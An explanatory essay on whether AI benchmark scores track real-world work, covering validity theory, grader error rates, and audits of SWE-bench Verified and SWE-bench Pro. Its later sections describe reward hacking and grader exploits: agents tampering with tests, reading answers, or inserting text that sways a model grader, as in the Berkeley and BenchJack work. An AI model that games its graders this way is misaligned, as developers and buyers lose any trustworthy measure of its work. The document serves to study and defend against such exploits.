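# Checking that an AI benchmark tracks real-world performance

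## What a benchmark score is meant to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, that decides whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers run AI systems through the tasks and report a score, usually the share of tasks passed, so that anyone can compare systems. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one. Lawmakers use them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as a systemic risk.

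AI benchmarking grew out of a funding problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded grand promises about machine translation and object recognition but could not tell whether anyone was getting closer to fulfilling them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in the late 1980s the agency settled on narrow problems, with public data for building models and separate, unseen data for scoring them. Researchers can use these scores to see which method does better on a given problem, but buyers also want the scores to show whether a higher-scoring system will do better at their own work.

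### One bug report, from task to score

A benchmark for coding agents, AI models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, might include a bug reported by a web shop's customers, whose discount codes stop working once a basket holds more than ten items. The task consists of the shop's code from before the fix and the text of the report. The grader is a set of automated tests, short programs that run the agent's edited code and check that a discount code now lowers the price of an eleven-item basket and that whatever worked before still works. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts, sets its limits, and controls its access to files and the internet. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did. If the benchmark has 200 such bugs and the agent's code passes the tests for 124 of them, the score is 62%.

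The shop wants a code change that its engineers accept and that keeps working in the months afterwards. This is the target outcome, and the tests are only a stand-in for it. An agent could pass the tests by writing a special rule for baskets of exactly eleven items, which would be a false pass. It could also repair the fault properly and fail because one test requires a particular wording in a message, which would be a false fail.

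The same bug can also be used to train a model. A developer lets the model attempt it many times, grades every attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The workspace is then a training environment, though the task need not change. To learn anything from a test afterwards, the developer has to keep some tasks of the same kind out of training (held-out tasks). The developer should also look for transfer, meaning gains on tasks or outcomes other than those the training aimed at. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, the developer ends up "teaching to the test", a comparison that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows from schools. A benchmark with the same flaw in its grader will then count the result as progress.

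### From a pass to a customer's job

It takes several inferences to get from "the agent passed these tasks" to "the agent will do this job for a customer." Educational testing has a standard account of these inferences. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises the version by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who held that anyone using a test score makes at least three: scoring, generalization and extrapolation.

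A recorded pass should mean that the agent completed the task using the ability being tested. Grader errors can make a pass misleading, but even a faultless grader doesn't guarantee that the agent used that ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the required condition *protocol validity*: a score supports a claim about a capability only when the test keeps that capability necessary for success. For example, an agent repairing software normally reads the project's files. If one of those files happens to contain the correct patch, the run measures only whether the agent can copy it.

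Next comes the step from "passed these tasks" to "can do tasks of this kind". This is a statistical estimate, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for it. The tasks must be independent of the model, so nobody trained on them. They must be independent draws from one population of tasks. And there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to put a number on. For a pass rate $S$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error is roughly

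$$\sqrt{S(1-S)/n},$$

which for 62% on 200 tasks comes to 3.4 percentage points, so the agent's true pass rate on such bugs could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 69%. The conditions can bend (some dependence between model and test data is tolerable, at the price of wider error bounds). The second one causes more trouble in practice, since bugs that a benchmark builder collects from a dozen popular open-source projects are hardly a random draw from anything a customer would recognise.

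The final link, extrapolation, runs from tasks of this kind to the customer's job, where the code is private, the bug reports are vague, and a human reviewer has opinions about style. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will do once the distribution shifts. That is true of the score on its own, but it leaves open whether outside evidence can fill the gap. Salaudeen and colleagues offer the more useful rule that the wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. For example, if a system solves International Math Olympiad problems, concluding that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra requires much less further evidence than concluding that it reasons like a human expert.

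Two pieces of evidence can each be sound but fail to support a conclusion together because they don't connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, works through a case from legal research in which this happens with benchmark evidence and a study of real deployment. In coding, the same problem would arise if a benchmark tested one model in one harness on Python, a field study followed another model in another harness on Java, and a sales presentation combined the results as if they described the same system and task.

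### Four kinds of validity

Testing specialists use *validity* for the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading of a score. The same benchmark can be valid for one claim and useless for another. Four kinds matter here:

- *Content validity*: the tasks cover the work in question. A set of bugs taken only from Python web code lacks it for a firm that writes brake controllers in C.
- *Convergent validity*: scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Agents that do well on one bug-fixing benchmark should do well on a second one that other people built.
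- *Discriminant validity*: scores agree less with measures of different abilities. If a bug-fixing benchmark ranks models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does, it may not be measuring bug-fixing in particular.
- *Criterion validity*: scores agree with an independent measure of the target outcome. Agents with higher scores should get more of their changes accepted by the shop's engineers.

Criterion validity is *concurrent* when a benchmark score agrees with another measure taken at the same time, and *predictive* when the score forecasts later results. Buyers need the predictive form, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) ties to performance in real deployment.

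A measure can fall short by covering too little of the ability or by letting something else affect the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the textbook names for these problems, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the second in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest test so far of convergent and discriminant validity on AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, and checked how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. One popular test of social bias agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues regressed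 agreement on both shared concept and shared scoring format for a subset of the benchmarks, format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138.

The analysis did not control for the general ability that raises a strong model's scores on nearly everything, which could by itself make "reasoning" hard to distinguish from "knowledge". It also covered only single-turn questions, not coding agents. Still, the format result suggests that two benchmarks may agree because they share a grader type, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is any good. Checking whether scores track the work requires comparing them with the criterion.

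### Level, ranking and gain

A benchmark score may be meant to show a system's level of performance ("this agent fixes 62% of such bugs"), its rank against other systems ("this agent is better than that one"), or its gain over an earlier version ("this version is better than the last"). These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

If a tenth of the 200 tasks have broken tests that reject every correct repair, every system's level comes out too low. The ranking stays the same because better and worse systems lose about the same proportion of their passes. The gain from one version to the next shrinks a little but keeps its sign, as long as neither version tampers with the tests. If the new version has learned to tamper with the broken tests, its level on those tasks is meaningless, its lead over systems that do not tamper is partly false, and its gain over its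 predecessor may be mostly false.

To show a system's level of performance, a benchmark therefore needs a trustworthy grader, representative tasks and a known way to convert passes into useful work. For a ranking, errors do little harm if they affect all systems equally, so the evidence has to show that they do and that the systems ran under comparable conditions. Showing a gain requires evidence about what changed between versions, and the developer has often been looking at the benchmark throughout development. Schools faced this problem first. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) concluded that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains when the scores have serious consequences, and proposed a framework for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones. A test that ranked students well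 before anyone had a reason to prepare for it can still give a false picture of improvement afterwards.

### Benchmark hacking, and what a gain is made of

*Benchmark hacking* is anything a developer or model does, intentionally or not, that raises a benchmark score without a matching gain in the target outcome. Luck alone is not hacking, but running the test ten times and publishing the best run is, because the developer's selection raised the score. A gain can be part real and part hacked. Benchmark points and accepted code changes are different units, so somebody has to establish how much the outcome normally improves with each point before judging whether the gains match.

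*Reward hacking* is the narrower term for a model itself exploiting a grader or task, in training or in a test, to score without doing the intended work. It covers a model that edits the tests during a benchmark run, as does the broader term, but a developer who trains a model on the kind of bug the benchmark tests most often may fit only the broader term.

Say the shop's supplier releases a new version, and its score on the 200 bugs rises from 50% to 62%. Those 24 extra passes might break down as follows (the figures are invented):

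| Source of the extra passes | Tasks | Points | Worth to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at finding and repairing faults | 10 | 5.0 | Carries over to its own bugs |
| Ability useful only here, such as knowing how this benchmark words its tests | 6 | 3.0 | None |
| Exploits, such as copying a fix left in the project's files | 5 | 2.5 | None, or harm |
| Noise, passes that a rerun would lose | 3 | 1.5 | None |

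The supplier can truthfully announce a 12-point gain, but the shop gets five points of real improvement if its bugs resemble the benchmark's. Another 5.5 points come from benchmark hacking. The difference between the announced and real gains can also reverse a ranking. A rival that scored 58% without benchmark hacking looks four points worse than the new version but is three points better, because real improvement raised the new version only from 50% to 55%.

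The score alone is not enough to fill in this table. Each row needs its own evidence: reruns for the noise, fresh tasks for the benchmark-only ability, and customers' results for the first row. For exploits, Shao and colleagues define a direct measure, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Without a fair comparison run, an auditor can still show that an agent used a shortcut, but not how many points it added.

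### Three hard cases

Whether practising the test format counts as hacking depends on which claim the score is used to support. Suppose the old version could repair most faults but lost passes by submitting its patches in the wrong file format. Some practice fixes this, and the score goes up. If the shop's own tools never required the format, the shop gains nothing and the increase is hacked, but the new score still describes the agent's repair skill more accurately than the old one did. Format also matters a good deal for human test-takers. *Relationships of Test Item Characteristics to Test Preparation/Test Practice Effects* (1986), a summary of ten studies, found that the effects of practice were strongly related to the item format and to the length and complexity of the directions. This sort of preparation should be visible in the scores, and IES's *Developing more effective test based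 accountability improving validity under high stakes conditions*, a US education research project, set out to look for it by checking whether scores rise most on the items whose pattern a teacher could have predicted.

Web search is harder to classify because the rules may allow it. Shao and colleagues insist that ordinary search can comply with every rule and still invalidate the measurement. In one of their cases, the task was to discover an efficient sorting procedure, but the best answer was already public, and the agent submitted it for full marks. The transcript showed no independent search for a solution. Whether that counts as hacking depends on the target outcome. An agent that looks up the manual for a payments library will do the same at the shop, where that is useful. An agent that looks up the published repair for the exact bug in the task is using a method that fails on private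 code, where no repair exists yet. The first search belongs in the top row of the table and the second in one of the rows below, even though both agents used the same permitted tool.

Tuning the harness can raise a benchmark score, but customers benefit only if they get the tuned harness and the tuning also helps with their own work. If a developer adds a step that makes the agent rerun all the tests before it submits, and ships that harness to customers, the gain is real. It should be credited to the whole system rather than the model, because a customer who takes the model alone will not get it. Tuning that consists of hints about the particular projects in the benchmark does not help with any other project.

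### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. In Marilyn Strathern's later and more familiar wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* applies this idea to benchmarks. A score is informative while it correlates with the ability it is meant to measure, and that correlation weakens as developers train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune models to raters' tastes.

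A benchmark score can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Among ordinary agents, those that pass more tests may well repair more faults, but that correlation describes the agents people happened to build. The agent with the highest attainable test score is not necessarily the one that repairs the most faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference population does not imply that the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the target. Developers deliberately search for high scorers, and the harder they search, the further they move from the population in which anyone checked the correlation.

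How far selecting on a benchmark score can mislead depends on the score's errors. Write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ the error, and keep only the systems in the top fraction $\alpha$ by score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews work on what happens as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. If extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme errors ($G$ has the heavier tail), stricter selection keeps improving the true result. As the errors' tail grows heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the selected systems falls to zero, and further selection becomes useless. In the worst case the correlation turns negative, and raising the score makes the true result worse. An exploit that passes every task at once looks very much like a heavy-tailed error, since real improvements in bug-fixing rarely raise a score by fifty points in one step. Goodhart's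 law is still only a tendency, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful.

How hard people try to game a test depends on their incentives. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, observes that no developer or company he has worked with would bypass its own unit tests, because the tests help it ship good software. A vendor that uses a benchmark for marketing lacks that reason not to game it. More realistic tasks don't fully solve the problem. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argued that aligning a school test with the curriculum is not enough to protect it from score inflation, and the same is largely true of building a benchmark from real bugs.

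### How well benchmark builders make their case

Ideally, the people who build benchmarks would supply some of the support that scores need, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature to see whether they do. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

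Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For convenience, 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the review's closest count of checks on criterion validity.

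Only 16.0% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, this does not mean that every reported difference is noise. But in most of these articles, readers cannot tell whether a lead is real or due to chance without calculating the uncertainty themselves, and the 200-bug example shows how wide the margin of error can be.

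A benchmark with no published validity argument may still predict useful work, but nobody has checked. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the review to call many benchmarks "largely useless". The review also has limits. Two reviewers who each coded a sample of 46 articles agreed moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 5.7% of the benchmarks cover code generation. Because the review draws on conference proceedings, it omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that buyers see most often.

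## Checking that a pass means the task was done

Anyone who has a benchmark's tasks and grader can check whether its passes and fails are correct, without waiting for results from customers. Checking takes computing time and good engineers, and has revealed errors large enough to reorder a leaderboard.

Most of the measurements come from two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three annotators reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI built as a harder successor, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Tasks in both have the same form as the web shop's discount-code bug, and the agent never sees the tests. The tests come from the change the project's developers made to solve the problem, and that change serves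 as the reference solution.

### The audit, step by step

An auditor can start by running each task's reference solution, which should pass. When one fails, the environment is often at fault. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks do not run reliably on its machines, some because a test needs the internet. When Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) overhauled SWE-bench Pro, as described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they removed a task that lacked a program its test needed. The test never ran, and the grader recorded a failure.

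The reference solution needs to be run several times, because some tests pass or fail at random, and run again in later months, because tasks go stale. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found stale tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues for maintaining benchmarks continuously, as developers maintain software.

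The next check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, such an agent passed 38%, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks the idle agent passed ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the bookings stay as they were. Leaving the booking alone is the right outcome, but an agent that never looked up the ticket rules hasn't shown that it knows them.

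The auditor then submits deliberately wrong answers. If even one passes, that proves the grader is too weak. One SWE-bench Pro task asked the agent to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, but the tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

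*SWE-ABS* (2026) finds weak tests automatically by generating plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, then writes new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, about one in five. Before that, the SWE-ABS team had inspected all 500 tasks and had to revise or remove the new tests for 53 of them, because those tests required details of the reference solution. Tightening a grader removes false passes but can easily add false fails, so the auditor has to check for both afterwards.

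False fails are harder to prove. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a failing patch proves nothing by itself, because either the patch or the tests may be wrong. One way to tell is to have experts solve the task blind, seeing only what the agent sees, and run the hidden tests on their solutions. Dan and colleagues did this each time they rewrote a task's instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution worked from the new instructions, and the team kept the rewrite only if the engineer's solution passed. One blind success shows that a task can be passed, but it takes several experts with different designs to show that the tests accept more than one good answer.

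Finally, people read what the agents did. When an agent's solution is incomplete, the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has the reviewer check whether the instructions required the missing part or only the tests did. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the instructions told agents to fall back on a folder's name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so the task was at fault. Reviewers also have to read passes, because an audit of failures alone cannot find a false pass.

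### What grader errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the true success rate, the share of tasks an agent really completes. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of its inadequate attempts that the grader accepts, and $b$ the false-fail rate, the share of its adequate attempts that the grader rejects. Then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Take an agent with $p = 60\%$ and a grader with $a = 10\%$ and $b = 15\%$. Out of 100 tasks:

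| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Task not done | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In the table, 13 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, but the errors partly cancel, so the observed score of 55% is only five points too low. Reviewers who read a random sample of passes will find that about 7% are false (4 of 55). They have to convert that share to get $a$, which is the number of false passes divided by the number of inadequate attempts (4 of 40, or 10%).

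Grading errors also make real gains look smaller. Each extra point of true success adds only $1-a-b$ points to the score, here 0.75, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 7.5. But if a new version is no better at the work and gets twice as many inadequate attempts past the grader, $a$ doubles to 20% and the score rises from 55% to 59%.

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate. For the shop's coding agent, which scored 62% on 200 bugs, the estimate is $(0.62-0.10)/0.75$, or about 69%. The correction also raises the standard error from 3.4 to 4.6 points, before including any uncertainty in $a$ and $b$.

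A perfect system, with $p = 100\%$, would score $1-b$, or 85%. No weaker system can beat that through ability, as the formula shows when rearranged:

$$\text{observed pass rate} = (1-b) - (1-p)(1-a-b).$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 100%, the last term can only lower the score. So if $b$ is accurate, a score clearly above $1-b$ cannot come from ability alone. The agent may know what the hidden tests require, perhaps because it saw them in training, or it may have found a way around the grader. The auditors may also have set $b$ too high. They estimate it from particular solutions, and an agent that follows a project's conventions closely may write fixes that the tests reject less often. A score above the ceiling is a reason to investigate which of these happened.

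### SWE-bench Verified: 59.4% of what?

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, and published its findings that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It ran its o3 model 64 times on every task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported.

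At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, a task from the code checker pylint was to add type hints to diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but the tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three in the same change. A further 5.1% had other problems.

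The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct work are a common cause of such failures, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, which shows that their tests accept at least one kind of solution, but the audit did not establish whether they also accept wrong ones. About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%), and possibly more, therefore have flaws of this kind. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

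Others have misreported the figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the share of the benchmark's tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite the audit as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions could pass, which gets the direction backwards. OpenAI's finding was that the tests reject correct solutions. (It also found that models had memorised some of the answers, which is one way to pass a test whose demands nobody could have guessed.)

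An earlier review was more favourable. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They extrapolated from this sample that 5% to 10% of the full benchmark was flawed, whereas OpenAI's engineers read 138 tasks and found about 82 flawed. Epoch AI, which published the earlier estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

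Of the studies here, only Aggarwal and Hu screened all 500 tasks for tests that demand too much. They gave two AI models the problem description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both answers were no. On tasks labelled using earlier audits or agent results, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. On the full benchmark, it flagged 23%. The labelled tasks were fairly clear-cut, however, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

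They then tried to measure how much the flagged tests affected scores. The 30 best submissions had passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. That gap could mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. One of these tasks is to stop a date-picking form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The original test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the task description.

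With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. Counting them as successes would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 points. If a submission had 380 passes, all genuine, and the grader had wrongly rejected another 45 patches, the grader's false-fail rate would be 45 out of 425, or about 11%. But loosening a test can also let incorrect patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches there passed too. Most of the 61% may well be correct, but it would be wrong to assume they all are.

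### SWE-bench Pro: why 30% broken is not a 30% false-fail rate

In February OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists three human checks, including a review of the tests for relevance and random failures. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

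The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. Investigator agents that could access the code and run the tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The "about 30%" is a round number between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true count could be higher.

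OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests require details that the instructions leave open. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Misleading prompts send the agent the wrong way or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. These three flaws make good work fail, which lowers scores. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, raises scores because the tests don't check everything the task required, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers named it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%.

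The finding that 30% of tasks are broken does not mean that $b = 30\%$, so it does not put the ceiling at 70% or prove that the models that had already reached 80.3% cheated. Some of the 30% are tasks with low-coverage tests, which raise scores. And a task with an overly strict test does not reject every correct solution, because some agents will happen to use the wording or function name that the test requires. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks have flaws that lower scores, and that each of those rejects 60% of good solutions. A perfect system would then fail 15% of the tasks, and the ceiling would be 85%. The 60% is invented. OpenAI did not measure the real rate, and without it the share of broken tasks does not determine the ceiling.

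Dan and colleagues went on to repair the benchmark. Automated checks, engineers' reviews and a final pass over the whole set led them to fix 391 tasks and discard 89. Sorting their published counts by direction gives:

| Main defect | Tasks | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or environment at fault | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Lowers |
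| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Raises |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | Unclear |

That makes 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, which is more than twice OpenAI's figure, but the two counts measure different things. For 223 of the 480, the only change specific to the task was to its grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the project's full set. Such a change can prevent a crash or a timeout even when nothing is wrong with the task as written.

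In the repaired set of 642 tasks, every reference solution passes and every empty submission fails. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 99.4%. If its passes are genuine, the grader rejects almost none of its correct solutions, so the repairs meant to prevent such rejections seem to have worked.

The rewrites also changed what the benchmark measures. Many instructions now state an exact value, name or ordering that the agent previously had to guess, which is fairer but makes the tasks less like the vague reports that a customer's engineers receive. The team used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find unfair tasks, so it was more likely to notice flaws that made those models fail than flaws that made other models fail. This might raise the two models' scores slightly, although engineers had to confirm each flag.

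### Scores without solving anything

The audits described so far deal with honest attempts that the grader misjudges. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested how high an agent could score by exploiting the grader without attempting the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported their first results in April. Without solving a single task, their program scored 100% on five of eight well-known agent benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

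In May, Wang and colleagues followed up with BenchJack, a system that searches for such weaknesses automatically. A coding agent maps a benchmark's scoring process, looks for flaws, then builds and runs an attack to confirm that the flaws matter. The attack must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

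Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The agent and the grader may share a workspace, which lets the agent alter what the grader relies on. The agent may have access to the answers. The grader may run code that the agent supplied, or accept a result that the agent could have written itself. If a model does the grading, text in an answer may manipulate it into giving a pass. Matching may be so loose that an answer containing many guesses passes, or the scoring logic may skip the check that matters. Some agents also have permissions the task does not require, which rarely breaks a benchmark on its own but makes other flaws worse. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the danger, because a single flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score.

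Repairs worked better on some benchmarks than on others. After a second coding agent patched the benchmarks once, almost none of the original attacks worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, were still highly exploitable. Both let the agent work in the same environment as the grader, and patching individual holes does not change that. On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10%. On two of these, OSWorld and WebArena (a benchmark of web tasks), it fell to zero, which means that BenchJack found no further attacks, although another attacker might.

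The lasting fix is to separate the agent from the grader, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-bench Pro. They save the agent's changes to the code, apply them to a fresh copy of the project, and run the tests there, so no other changes the agent made are carried over. While the agent works, its only network access is to the model that drives it.

Builders who want to avoid these problems can work from a checklist. The one from Wang and colleagues has 30 yes-or-no questions, mostly about preventing the agent from tampering with the grader, and it includes the do-nothing agent. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist from Zhu and colleagues is broader. It covers whether an agent needs the ability being tested to succeed, whether a pass means the task was done, and whether the builders report the benchmark's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with seven on the first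 point, seven on the second, and all ten on the third. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, they found a grader that searched a log for a certain command without checking that the command had ever run, which had inflated scores by 32.5 points. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should include its audit findings and a second score on any cleaner subset that exists.

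A benchmark can be exploitable without any agent having exploited it. BenchJack looked for the highest score it could get without doing the work, while most agents that developers test are instructed to do the work. In the formula, $a$ therefore depends on both the grader and the agent. The same grader might pass 5% of the bad attempts from an agent that tries honestly and nearly all of them from one that attacks the grader. Agents have exploited such flaws in real runs, but we can't tell how often a given agent did so from how exploitable the benchmark is. To find that out for a particular score, someone has to read the transcripts, or fix the flaws and run the same system again.

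## Checking whether the model had seen the answers or practised for the test

Fixing the grader doesn't help if the agent already has the answer. A model that remembers the published fix for a bug will pass every test, and its pass will look the same as one earned by finding the fault. Remembering that fix doesn't help the web shop. A model may also score well without having seen the answers because it trained on so many similar tasks, and it is harder to say whether that training helps the shop.

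### How answers reach the training data

Developers train language models on text and code from the public web, and benchmark builders often collect their tasks there too. The bug reports and fixes behind SWE-bench Verified were online before the benchmark existed. Publishing a benchmark puts more copies online. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on a Hugging Face forum, points out that SWE-bench Verified's tasks, solutions, harnesses and analyses became widely available.

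Sometimes a large part of a test set gets into the training data word for word. Olmo 3 is one of the few recent models whose developers publish the training data, so outsiders can check. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and has since fixed the error.

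More often, the training data contains the same problem in other words. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, is to flatten a nested list. Olmo 3's training data included a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an example a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. Semantic duplicates can arise without copying because, as Spiesberger and colleagues noted in an earlier draft, people invent similar exercises independently.

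Developers usually filter benchmark material out of their training data by looking for matching text. GPT-3's filter matched runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's matched strings of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and other published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A developer who reports having "decontaminated" the data has therefore removed near-verbatim copies but probably few other duplicates.

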